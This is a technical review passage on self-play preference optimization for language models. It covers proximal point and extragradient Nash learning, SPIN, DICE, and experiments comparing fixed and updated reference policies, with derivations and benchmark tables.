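Li and colleagues treat self-play as imitation learning. Even in this setting, where the policy learns from demonstrations, they define the duality gap for the average policy, while their algorithm returns the last policy.

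Swamy and colleagues return the policy that performs best on validation data, which works when there is a clear winner. When preferences are cyclic, the choice depends on the opponents in the validation set, because every policy near a pure response loses badly to some other policy. They note that one could replace the exponential update with an optimistic version of mirror descent to make the last iterate converge. One could also train a new model on responses sampled from all the checkpoints, since a single policy can in principle represent the mixture, but this adds a training stage and approximation error.

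One of their experiments shows the cycling in a trained network. A simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and the preferences compare where it ends up. Each position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the center win. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the final positions evenly around the center. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles around the center, so only the average over training resembled the equilibrium.

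### Do human preferences form cycles?

Swamy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues cite two psychological studies, May (1954) and Tversky (1969), as evidence of intransitive preferences. Swamy and colleagues cite Tversky for individual decisions and May for groups. The studies show that human choices can be cyclic, but they long predate language models, so they don't show how often this happens when people compare a model's responses.

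Zhang and colleagues add that Bradley–Terry reward models predict human choices with only about 70% accuracy, and that models that read both responses together are clearly more accurate. These results are evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, or at least against the reward networks fitted under it, but not necessarily evidence of cycles. In the example with A, B and C, no reward function reproduces the probabilities, yet A is a Condorcet winner and self-play converges to it. Disagreement between raters also limits the accuracy of any model, even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking.

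Among these works, only Chen and colleagues count cycles. They built preference matrices over four responses per prompt from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and after filtering had 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The cyclic share is 2.3%, but this does not measure how often human comparisons form cycles. HelpSteer rates each response separately on several attributes. To turn the ratings into preferences, they picked an attribute at random for each pair, so they might compare different pairs from the same prompt on different attributes. This can create a cycle even when every rater is consistent. But using only four responses could also miss cycles, since a language model can produce vastly more. On the cyclic matrices, their simulated loops oscillated more strongly when the reference followed the current policy more closely.

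If one response beats every member of a cycle, the loop still converges to that response when its steps are small enough. If the cycle is among the best responses but its margins are small, it barely affects a short run. With a = 0.02, so that each winner is preferred 52% of the time, a full turn at η = 1 takes about 544 rounds.

In many training loops, a model supplies the labels. A reward model assigns each response a number, so its preferences are always transitive, and self-play with such a labeller cannot cycle even if human preferences do. PairRM scores pairs directly, and Wu and colleagues note that its scores need not be transitive, so it could introduce cycles that human preferences don't contain. *RSPO* warns that after many rounds without an anchor, the policy may be far from the base model and produce responses on which a small preference model like PairRM is least reliable.

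Published language-model runs are too short to show whether the policies cycle. In the three-response game, a policy near the equilibrium turns around it by less than 90 degrees per round at any step size, so a full circle takes more than four rounds. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, too few to show a full circle even if their labels had been strongly cyclic.

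## Resetting the reference only after each preference game is solved

In the unanchored loop, the last policy π_t serves as both the reference and the opponent. The opponent stays the same while the new policy trains, so each round produces a good answer to a policy that the loop then discards. A two-level loop avoids this by letting the opponent change together with the policy:

1. Freeze the latest policy π_t as the reference.
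2. Solve the preference game in which both players incur a KL penalty of weight 1/η for diverging from π_t. Call its equilibrium π_{t+1}.
3. Make π_{t+1} the new reference and repeat.

The equilibrium condition for a regularized game, with π_t in place of the base model, gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t × exp(ηPπ_{t+1}).

The one-level loop has Pπ_t in the exponent instead. Both loops reset the reference to the last policy and differ only in the opponent. Resetting the reference only after each game is solved is the proximal point method. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) trace this method to Martinet's 1970 work in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

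### Why the distance to the equilibrium falls

Let π* be a Nash equilibrium of the original preference game, and assume that the base model gives some probability to every response that π* uses. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y beats π_{t+1}) − log Z.

Averaging both sides over responses from π* turns the left side into KL(π* || π_t) − KL(π* || π_{t+1}). Averaging over responses from π_{t+1} turns it into KL(π_{t+1} || π_t), and the win rate on the right becomes 1/2, because a policy beats itself half the time. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z:

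KL(π* || π_{t+1}) = KL(π* || π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} || π_t) − η[P(π* beats π_{t+1}) − 1/2].

An equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy, so the bracket is never negative. The distance to π* therefore falls in every round by at least KL(π_{t+1} || π_t), whatever the step size.

The same steps for the one-level loop give

KL(π* || π_{t+1}) = KL(π* || π_t) + KL(π_t || π_{t+1}) − η[P(π* beats π_t) − 1/2].

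In rock-paper-scissors, the bracket is zero because every policy ties with the equilibrium. The distance then grows by exactly KL(old || new) in the one-level loop and shrinks by exactly KL(new || old) in the two-level loop.

The table shows the earlier example, in which each winner is preferred 80% of the time (a = 0.3) and η = 5, with every inner game solved exactly.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from equilibrium, two-level | Distance from equilibrium, one-level |
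|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.0006 | 1.58 |

The policy still circles the equilibrium but spirals inward. After ten rounds, the best opponent wins 51% of the time against it, compared with 61% against the one-level policy.

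Comparing the new policy with the previous checkpoint would not distinguish the two loops, because the earlier formula for its win rate against that checkpoint holds in both.

### Convergence to the exact equilibrium

The distance cannot fall below zero, so the movements KL(π_{t+1} || π_t) have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. The policies could still stall at one that is not an equilibrium, because a tilt cannot bring back a response whose probability has reached zero in the limit.

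*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) excludes this by assuming that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the base model can produce. The falling distance then keeps every probability away from zero, and the paper proves that the last policy converges to an equilibrium. The assumption is strong because it requires every response to win exactly half the time against that equilibrium, so a single response that loses to all the others violates it. A language model gives some probability even to gibberish, so the assumption normally fails.

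A Condorcet winner c also violates the assumption, but the identity above still proves convergence. Because π* always produces c, the distance is −log π_t(c). If c beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + m, each round raises log π(c) by at least ηm(1 − π_{t+1}(c)). The winner's probability therefore tends to one at any step size, whereas the earlier argument for the one-level loop needed η < m.

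Wang and colleagues treat the equilibrium as unique and prove that the last policy converges to it from any start that gives every response some probability. Neither of these two convergence theorems gives a rate for the outer rounds. For the average of π_1 to π_T, a rate follows from the update by the same argument as before:

P(y beats average) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π_0(y))/(ηT).

The corresponding bound for the one-level loop has an additional η/8 term, so the step size must shrink. Without that term, guaranteeing a duality gap of 0.02 with three equally likely responses takes about 110/η rounds instead of 5,500, but each round involves solving a game.

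### What the inner game costs

The inner game is easier than the original one because the penalty gives it a single equilibrium that attracts simple learning rules. Liu and colleagues solve it by mirror descent with an inner step size, written h here. Starting from μ_1 = π_t, each inner step is

μ_{k+1} ∝ μ_k^(1−h/η) × π_t^(h/η) × exp(hPμ_k).

The first two factors pull the policy back towards the frozen reference, and the third raises the probability of responses that beat the current inner policy. In the common notation, Liu and colleagues prove that if h is at most 2η/(2 + η²), each step multiplies the bound on the KL distance to the inner equilibrium by 1 − h/(2η). At the largest permitted h, this factor is 1 − 1/(2 + η²). Reducing the bound a hundredfold takes about 11 steps at η = 1 and about 122 at η = 5. A weaker penalty (larger η) therefore means fewer outer rounds but more steps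 in each inner game. The distance to π* falls at any η, so developers can change η between rounds.

Each inner step needs new comparisons because the opponent has changed, so a two-level round has to alternate between labelling and training, whereas a one-level round can collect all its labels at the start. Alternating is feasible when a preference model supplies the labels but expensive when people do.

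Many existing methods can carry out an inner step. Liu and colleagues list PPO, DPO, IPO, SPPO and REBEL among them, and base their practical version on iterative Nash policy optimization. Wang and colleagues note that any method whose last policy converges in the regularized game, such as Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD, can solve the inner game.

Wang and colleagues' method, magnetic preference optimization (MPO), adds two penalties to each inner step. One pulls the policy towards the frozen reference, which they call the magnet, and the other pulls it towards the latest inner policy. If h is small enough, each step shrinks the inner distance by a factor of at least 1 + h/η.

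Unlike the theory, their practical algorithm draws the opponent's responses from the frozen reference and replaces the opponent only when it replaces the reference. Against this fixed opponent, the inner loop converges to π_t exp(ηPπ_t)/Z, which is the one-level round. On purely cyclic preferences, solving each round to convergence would therefore make the policies spiral outward. Their penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to step sizes of 5 and 3.3, close to the rock-paper-scissors example. The experiments ran for only three or four rounds of self-play, again too few to show a full cycle.

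### One inner step, two, or many

The one-level loop is a two-level loop that stops after one inner step. Starting from μ_1 = π_t with h = η, the first step gives π_t exp(ηPπ_t)/Z. A second step of the same size measures win rates against that trial policy:

π_trial ∝ π_t × exp(ηPπ_t), π_{t+1} ∝ π_t × exp(ηPπ_trial).

This pair of steps is the extragradient method from optimization. The trial policy is only a forecast of the next opponent, and the actual update starts again from π_t.

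A cheaper forecast extrapolates from the last two policies. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses this idea in a method called ONPO. Each round collects comparisons from the current policy and fits two regressions to them. The first updates an auxiliary policy, and the second starts from the result and applies the same comparisons again. If both regressions are exact, the combined update is

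π_{t+1} ∝ π_t × exp(ηP(2π_t − π_{t−1})).

The exponent assumes that the next policy will move as far again, in the same direction, as the last one did.

For rock-paper-scissors with a = 0.3, a first-order calculation near the equilibrium gives the long-run change per round in the length of the policy's deviation from it.

| Update | Opponent in the exponent | Sets of comparisons per round | Change at η = 1 | Change at η = 5 |
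|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-level loop | π_t | 1 | +1.5% | +32% |
| Optimistic | 2π_t − π_{t−1} | 1 | −1.6% | +65% |
| Extragradient | π_trial | 2 | −1.5% | −10% |
| Proximal point | π_{t+1} | one per inner step | −1.5% | −24% |

With small steps, one extra set of comparisons works nearly as well as solving the inner game. With large steps, the forecasts become inaccurate. The optimistic update spirals outward once η exceeds 1/a (3.3 here), and the extragradient update does so once η exceeds √3/a (5.8). Only the proximal point update contracts at every step size.

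ONPO's proven rate is for the average policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) reports that the number of rounds ONPO needs to reach a duality gap of ε grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for SPPO. But ONPO returns the last policy. The calculation above suggests that this policy also converges near a cyclic equilibrium when the steps are small, but it doesn't guarantee convergence in general.

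### Extragradient steps with a fixed anchor

EGPO applies extragradient steps to a single regularized game whose reference is always the base model. Both of its steps contain the factors π_t^(1−h/η) and π_0^(h/η), where h is again the size of a step and 1/η is the weight of the penalty. Let π_η be the equilibrium of this regularized game. After T updates, Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected distance to it satisfies

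E[KL(π_η || π_T)] ≤ (1 − h/η)^T KL(π_η || π_0) + 4ησ² log(3N),

where N is the number of possible responses and σ² bounds the variance of the noise in the estimated win rates. The first term shrinks exponentially. The second is a floor that further training does not lower.

EGPO can also approach an equilibrium of the original game without resetting the reference. The regularized equilibrium results from one exact two-level round, so the bound on the average policy applies to it with T = 1. No response y beats it with probability above 1/2 + log(1/π_0(y))/η, which approaches 1/2 as η grows. Zhou and colleagues start from a uniform policy, set η = 4 log(N)/ε, and prove that the last policy's duality gap is at most ε after a number of updates that grows roughly as 1/(hε).

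With the extragradient step, h does not have to shrink as η grows. For plain mirror descent, Liu and colleagues' bound on h falls roughly as 2/η, so the number of inner steps in their guarantee grows as η² instead of η.

This method needs many comparisons when updates are noisy. With 1,000 responses and a target gap of 0.02, η is about 1,400 and the floor is about 44,000σ². Bringing the floor below 0.1 would take roughly 110,000 comparisons per response at every step. The theorem for the original game therefore covers only exact updates.

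The permitted h is also at most 1/(1/η + 2N + 1), which is extremely small for a language model. This restriction appears avoidable, because the proof bounds the preference matrix by its largest row sum, which can be as large as N, but could instead use its largest entry, which is at most 1.

Zhou and colleagues object to two-level loops because developers approximate each inner minimization with a few gradient steps, and the errors accumulate. They show that each half of an EGPO update equals one gradient step on a version of the IPO loss, provided that the policy has a separate logit for each response and pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses. For text, they approximate uniform sampling by raising the temperature to 2 and sampling from the ten most likely tokens.

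### What remains proven when the inner game is solved roughly

Suppose the inner solver stops early, so that log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) differs from its value in the exact update by an error e(y). Repeating the proof with this error shows that the distance to π* still falls in a round if KL(π_{t+1} || π_t) exceeds the range of e (its largest value minus its smallest). A rough solution is therefore good enough far from the equilibrium, where the policy moves a lot in each round. These moves shrink as the policy gets closer, so the proof guarantees progress only up to a distance from the equilibrium that depends on the error.

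The errors raise the best opponent's win rate against the average policy by at most (average range of e)/η. At η = 1, errors between −1% and +1% in the probability ratios raise it by at most about two percentage points. The bound uses the worst error over all responses, including those that training never samples, and nobody can measure that error for a language model.

Wang and colleagues state a stronger result, that the last policy's duality gap shrinks as 1/√N over N outer rounds when each game is solved approximately. They assume a penalty with bounded curvature, and at one point in the proof they replace the KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance. The KL penalty's curvature grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the result does not directly cover the loop in this section. They also analyze resets after a fixed number of inner steps, but the convergence proof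 lets that number go to infinity.

Tiapkin and colleagues obtain a complete guarantee by changing the target. They keep a penalty of weight τ towards the base model in every round and add the penalty of weight 1/η towards the last outer policy. The rounds then converge to the equilibrium of the game anchored at the base model, which other policies can still beat more than half the time. If π_τ is that equilibrium and δ bounds the squared error of each inner solution, measured by how far its gradient is from constant across responses, then after k outer rounds

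KL(π_τ || π_k) ≤ (1 + τη/2)^(−k) KL(π_τ || π_0) + 2δ/τ².

The fixed anchor shrinks errors from earlier rounds, so they do not accumulate. As τ approaches zero, however, this contraction disappears and the error term grows without limit, so the result does not extend to the original game.

### Guarantees for parameterized policies

The results so far treat the policy as a list of probabilities that training can adjust freely. Tiapkin and colleagues also analyze policies with trainable parameters. Their basic method takes policy-gradient steps against the current policy, with the base model as the fixed reference. Up to scaling and clipping, it is equivalent to online IPO, in which the current policy supplies the responses for comparison.

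The best response to the policy changes whenever the policy does, so an update that improves the policy against its current opponent can make it easier for a new opponent to beat. To control this, the proof requires the penalty weight τ to be at least G²/m, where G measures how strongly a change in the parameters can change the policy and m measures how steep the objective remains away from its optimum. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether this condition is necessary for the method or only for the proof. In their simulations with a weak penalty, the policy's weakness against its best opponent did not fall steadily.

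The proximal penalty removes the condition because it raises each inner game's total penalty weight to τ + 1/η, so a small η makes the game stable even when τ is small. The number of outer rounds grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. For a table of logits and a single prompt, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε gradient updates and 1/ε² comparisons. For certain parameterized policies over many prompts, it takes on the order of 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, and there is an extra error that depends on how well the parameters can represent the solution.

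These guarantees rest on assumptions that nobody has verified for large language models. The objective must have no flat regions far from its optimum, and the batches must grow during training. The constants also depend on how small the base model's probabilities are, and they are very small for long texts.

The practical version, Nash Prox, has no separate inner loop. It replaces the last outer policy with a moving average of the network's weights, which follows the current policy with a delay. If each gradient step moves the average a fraction κ of the way towards the current weights, about 1/κ steps correspond to one inner game. Nash Prox needs little more compute than online IPO, but the theorems do not cover it. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments. They estimated that the existing implementations would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.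 Much of EGPO's running time came from repeatedly moving the optimizer's state in and out of memory, which a better implementation might reduce.

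## Rounds that learn from demonstrations or from the model's own scores

All the loops so far need a reward model or a preference judge to score new responses in every round. Two methods don't need either. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) treats a fixed set of demonstrations as the preferred responses. DICE (self-alignment with DPO implicit rewards) ranks new responses by how much the previous round of training changed their probabilities. Both use the DPO loss and reset the reference after every round, but they have different end points.

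### SPIN and the demonstration distribution

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce demonstrations. In each round, the latest policy π_t generates a response to every prompt in the demonstration set. DPO then uses the demonstration as the winner and the model's response as the loser, without any check on which is better, and π_t as the reference.

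Let p_data be the distribution that the demonstrations come from. Response a appears as the winner and b as the loser with probability p_data(a)π_t(b), and the reverse happens with probability p_data(b)π_t(a). Among the pairs that contain both, a therefore wins with probability

p_data(a)π_t(b) / [p_data(a)π_t(b) + p_data(b)π_t(a)] = σ(r_t(a) − r_t(b)), where r_t(y) = log(p_data(y)/π_t(y)).

This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward r_t, so an exact DPO round tilts π_t by r_t:

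log π_{t+1} = (1 − η) log π_t + η log p_data + constant.

Chen, Deng and colleagues prove the same formula, writing λ for the penalty weight 1/η. A round leaves the policy unchanged only if r_t is the same for every response the policy can produce. If the policy covers all the demonstrations, a constant r_t means that π_t equals p_data.

The demonstration distribution is also a fixed point for other convex, decreasing losses. When demonstrations and model responses have the same distribution, the margin between winner and loser averages zero for any new policy. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is then lowest when every margin is zero, so leaving the policy unchanged minimizes it.

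### Which step sizes converge

Subtracting log p_data from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the policy's deviation from p_data, measured in log-odds, by 1 − η. After t rounds,

π_t ∝ p_data × (π_0/p_data)^((1−η)^t).

If η is at most 1, the policy approaches p_data without overshooting, and at η = 1 it reaches p_data in one round. If η is between 1 and 2, the policy overshoots in every round but still converges. At η = 2 it alternates between two policies, and above 2 its deviations from p_data grow. DPO's β is 1/η, so the policy converges when β is above 1/2, and does so without overshooting when β is at least 1.

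Suppose the demonstrations contain response A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the base model produces each half the time. The table gives the probability of A.

| Rounds | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 2 | 74% | 80% | 74% | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 77% | 80% | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 | 79% | 80% | 79% | 50% | 0% |

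Chen, Deng and colleagues infer from the formula that SPIN naturally converges to p_data, and advise a stronger penalty as the policy gets closer. The formula implies convergence only for η below 2, however far the policy is from p_data. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that each round reduces KL(p_data || π_t) to at most 1 − η times its previous value, but only for η up to 1.

In practice, from the second round on, Chen, Deng and colleagues draw the losing responses from the last two policies. A first-order calculation near p_data gives the same limit for convergence, η = 2. Mixing the two policies slows convergence at η = 1, where the deviation from p_data shrinks by about 30% per round instead of vanishing in one round.

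### Why real runs need not diverge

The SPIN code that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) released defaults to β = 0.1, so η = 10. Each exact round would then multiply every deviation by −9. In the example, A's probability would rise to 99.9999% in the first round and fall below 10^(−48) in the second.

Real training stops long before that. If a round covers only a fraction f of the change in log-odds that the exact solution requires, it is equivalent to an exact round with step size fη. The rounds therefore converge as long as fη stays below 2, which at η = 10 means covering less than a fifth of the change. The first gradient step points towards the demonstrations whatever β is, and a round overshoots only if it continues past p_data.

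A finite dataset also makes the exact solution unreachable. Each prompt typically has one demonstration, and the model almost never reproduces a long text word for word, so the demonstration wins every sampled pair. The best-fitting log-ratios are then infinite at any β. The loss becomes flat once the policy separates the sampled pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues observed this in SPIN, where the gradient norm fell from about 10^4 to about 10^(−4) during training. Separating the pairs need not change the policy much overall, because any single long response has negligible probability.

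This could also explain why SPIN needs several rounds. When Chen, Deng and colleagues extended the first round, scores rose mainly in the first two passes over the data and then levelled off below the second round's result. New responses from the updated policy provide pairs that training has not yet separated.

### Training results

Chen, Deng and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues. Using 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, they raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 60.8 after one round, 62.1 after two and 63.2 after four. The first round raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by more than 10%. Two more passes of SFT improved the average by less than 1%. SPIN roughly matched DPO trained on 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 after one round, and outperformed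 it after two.

The exact theory does not explain the advantage over SFT, because the SFT loss also reaches its minimum at p_data. Any difference must come from finite data, the limits of the network, or incomplete training.

A later comparison found a smaller advantage. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on UltraChat with SFT, SPIN, and two newer variants. SPACE uses noise-contrastive estimation, and SPIF is their own method. The table shows the average of the four benchmarks in their main results.

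| Method | Rounds | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT | – | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 1 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 73.0 |
| SPIN | 2 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| SPIN | 3 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 3 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 3 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

On these benchmarks, three rounds of SPIN did about as well as SFT, as we would expect from two methods with the same target. On GSM8K, SPIN scored higher than SFT by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B.

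SPIF replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls the implied reward, β log(π/π_t), towards 0.5 for demonstrations and −0.5 for the model's own responses. It also adds a penalty that limits the change from the previous policy. Without this penalty, at the experiments' setting of β = 0.001, the exact solution would change log-probabilities by up to 500 per round before renormalization, and the rounds would diverge. With the penalty, the limit is about 1. Yet when Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty, scores after three rounds fell by only 1.9 points on one benchmark and by less than 0.4 on the other three, so training must have stopped far short of the exact solution.

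### The imitation reading and its ceiling

Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, a game between a policy and a reward learner. The reward learner fits a score that separates demonstrations from the policy's responses, and the policy then changes to raise the score of its responses. In SPIN, one network is both the policy and the reward learner, because the log-ratio of its new and old probabilities serves as the score. Li, Zhang and colleagues also show that the logistic loss minimizes a KL divergence from the demonstrations, while a linear loss minimizes total variation distance.

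They conclude that the imitation target sets a ceiling on how much repeated rounds of self-play can improve a model. Chen, Deng and colleagues had already acknowledged such a ceiling for SPIN. They describe the target as human data, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the ceiling in their experiments was the quality of those models' responses.

The argument holds for the limit of exact, convergent rounds, but a policy can score above the demonstrators before reaching that limit. In the example with η = 1.5, A's probability reaches 89% after one round, compared with 80% in the demonstrations, so the policy is temporarily more accurate than its target if A is the correct answer. Choosing the most likely response instead of sampling would also give A every time.

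Li, Zhang and colleagues extend the ceiling to self-play on preferences, where the target is whatever the preference judge favors. In that setting, the judge's preferences limit what the policy can learn, regardless of the quality of any demonstrations. For iterative DPO, they also rely on the contraction claim, which the fixed-reward formula contradicts.

In a longer run on Qwen3-4B, SPIF's average score levelled off after the third of six rounds. This is consistent with the ceiling, but shrinking gradients or overfitting could also cause the plateau. The benchmarks do not measure how close the policy is to the demonstration distribution.

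### DICE and its recursion

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that has had one round of DPO on an ordinary preference dataset. This counts as the first round, so π_0 is the model before DPO and π_1 is the model after it. A DPO round with step size η_t implies the reward (1/η_t) log(π_t/π_{t−1}). The paper's method, DICE, uses this log-ratio to score new responses from π_t, then runs DPO on the resulting pairs with π_t as the reference.

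Suppose that the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with the implied reward and that each round is exact. The next tilt multiplies the implied reward by η_{t+1}, so

log π_{t+1} − log π_t = ρ (log π_t − log π_{t−1}) + constant, where ρ = η_{t+1}/η_t.

In DPO's notation, ρ is the old β divided by the new one. Every round repeats the previous change, scaled by ρ. The implied reward itself stays the same, up to a constant. If r_1 is the reward that the first round learned,

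π_t ∝ π_0 × exp((η_1 + … + η_t) r_1).

If ρ is a constant below 1, the step sizes add up to η_1/(1 − ρ), and the policy converges to the result of a single DPO round on the original labels with that larger step size. In the earlier example, A starts at 10% with a reward advantage of ln 3. With η_1 = 1 and ρ = 1/2, A's probability rises to 25%, 37% and 43% in the first three rounds and converges to 50%. With ρ = 1, the rounds are the same as with a fixed external reward, so the policy converges to the responses with the highest r_1, whether or not those rewards are accurate.

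Keeping ρ below 1 requires a stronger penalty in each new round. Chen, Liu and colleagues instead chose a β of either 0.01 or 0.1 in the first self-scored round and kept it fixed, so ρ was 1 from then on.

Exact rounds of this kind add no information beyond the original preference data. Rounds in practice can still help, because DICE applies what the model learned to the model's own responses. The initial DPO training compared only responses from a fixed dataset. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest this difference is one of the main sources of the gains.

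### What hard labels change

For each prompt, DICE samples 16 responses and always labels the highest-scoring one the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, rather than drawing labels from a Bradley–Terry model. The size of the reward difference and ρ therefore no longer matter. If every pair of responses occurs in the comparisons, the labels are again unanimous, and an exact DPO round puts all its probability on the top-scoring response at any β. Only stopping early prevents this. Each round of DICE lasts 300 gradient steps, or one pass over 9,600 pairs.

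When training is incomplete, the next log-ratio also contains the last round's errors. If a round accidentally makes a response more likely, the increase counts as a sign of quality in the next round and is reinforced. At ρ = 1 in the recursion, an error from round j enters the log-probabilities after round t a total of t − j + 1 times. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their sum therefore grows roughly in proportion to t^(3/2), while the learned preference grows only in proportion to t. Suppose each round adds 1 to the log-odds of the better response, with an error of standard deviation 0.5. After 12 rounds, the learned preference has grown by 12, but the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 12.7. With new external labels in each round, that standard deviation would be 1.7.

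DICE brings in outside information through two corrections. It subtracts a length penalty from the score, because the winners were otherwise 1,031 characters longer than the losers on average. It also mixes in pairs from the original preference dataset. The best share of original pairs was 50% for the Zephyr model and 10% for the DPO-trained Llama 3 model.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. In the alternative method, the model grades its own responses in words.

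| Self-scored rounds | Zephyr 7B, DICE | Zephyr 7B, written grades | Llama 3 8B, DICE | Llama 3 8B, written grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 20.6 | 16.9 |

Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned their settings on this benchmark, but two rounds of DICE also improved results on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions. Llama 3's score rose from 22.3 to 39.1 and Zephyr's from 10.2 to 18.5.

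In the third round, DICE lost most of its gains on both models. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed. Overoptimization of the first learned reward or accumulated errors in the log-ratio could also cause the decline. However, Llama 3 also declined when trained with the written grades, which do not use the log-ratio, so errors in the log-ratio are probably not the only cause. In the first self-scored round, the implied reward agreed with GPT-4o on 70% of 500 pairs, compared with 62% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. Without the same measurement in the third round, we cannot tell whether the scores had become less accurate.

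## Language-model experiments that compare fixed and updated references

SPIN and DICE reset the reference in every round, so their results cannot show how the same training would have gone with a fixed reference. Showing that requires two runs with the same model, data and number of rounds that differ only in the reference policy. Few experiments come close to this comparison. The most direct ones date from 2024 and early 2025 and use models of at most 12 billion parameters.

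### A fixed and a last-round reference on math problems

Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve math problems with a Python interpreter. They divided 60,000 prompts into three sets, one for each round. In every round they sampled 30 solutions per prompt and paired a solution that reached the known answer with one that did not. They trained for at most one pass over the resulting 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, using a version of DPO that leaves the interpreter's output out of the loss. The penalty weight was 0.1, so η = 10. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set.

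| Reference | Rounds | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before DPO | 0 | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Last round's policy | 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Last round's policy | 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Last round's policy | 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Starting model, kept fixed | 3 | 79.9 | 48.0 |

After three rounds, the gap between the two rules is about three standard errors on each test set, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it. But each setting has only one score, so we cannot tell how much two runs with identical settings would differ.

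The two rules are identical in the first round, because the last policy is then the starting model. So the run with the fixed reference presumably also scored near 81.5 and 49.1 after one round, and gained nothing in the next two. Its final scores are lower, but only by about one standard error. Exact rounds with a fixed reference would also produce no gain after the first round.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that resetting works better here because it removes the penalty for leaving the starting model, and because checking final answers gives a more accurate reward than those used for chat. But at η = 10, that penalty hardly restricts the exact optimum. If correct solutions get a reward of 1 and others get 0, optimizing exactly against a fixed reference multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e^10, or about 22,000. Correct solutions made up 47% of the samples in the first round, so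 they would make up more than 99.9% at the optimum, even with a fixed reference. The runs must therefore differ in how close training gets to the optimum.

The share of correct solutions among the samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the third. The log-odds of a correct solution rose by roughly 0.6 per round, whereas exact optimization would have added 10 per round.

The shape of the DPO loss may explain why the reference still matters. DPO weights each pair by the probability that the current policy's implied reward gives to the wrong label. Resetting the reference to the current policy makes this weight 1/2 for every pair. Suppose earlier rounds have raised the log-ratio of correct to incorrect solutions by 50 relative to the starting model. With a fixed reference and a penalty weight of 0.1, a new pair starts with a weight of σ(−5), or 0.7%, so the policy learns almost nothing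 from it.

Gaps of this size occur. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probability was −166 for the chosen solutions and −350 for the rejected ones. The last two policies had sampled both kinds of solution, so the reference's gap was presumably much smaller.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the reference rule, because the runs weren't matched for penalty strength. For exact rounds, three resets at a weight of 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.033, so a matched run with a fixed reference would have used 0.033. At that weight, the loss would also have flattened later. Xiong and colleagues report other weights only for runs with resets, so we don't know how a fixed reference would have done with a weaker penalty. With resets, a weight of 0.01 gave 81.7 on GSM8K and 50.1 on MATH, and a weight of 0.5 gave 82.8 and 49.7. Both runs beat the fixed reference.

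### Updating the reference on a fixed dataset

Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference while training on a fixed set of preference pairs. This isolates the effect of the reference rule better, but it doesn't test rounds with new samples. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every τ gradient steps. A soft update moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way towards the policy's weights after every step. At α = 0.6, the reference trails the policy by less than one gradient step, so there is very little distance between them to penalize.

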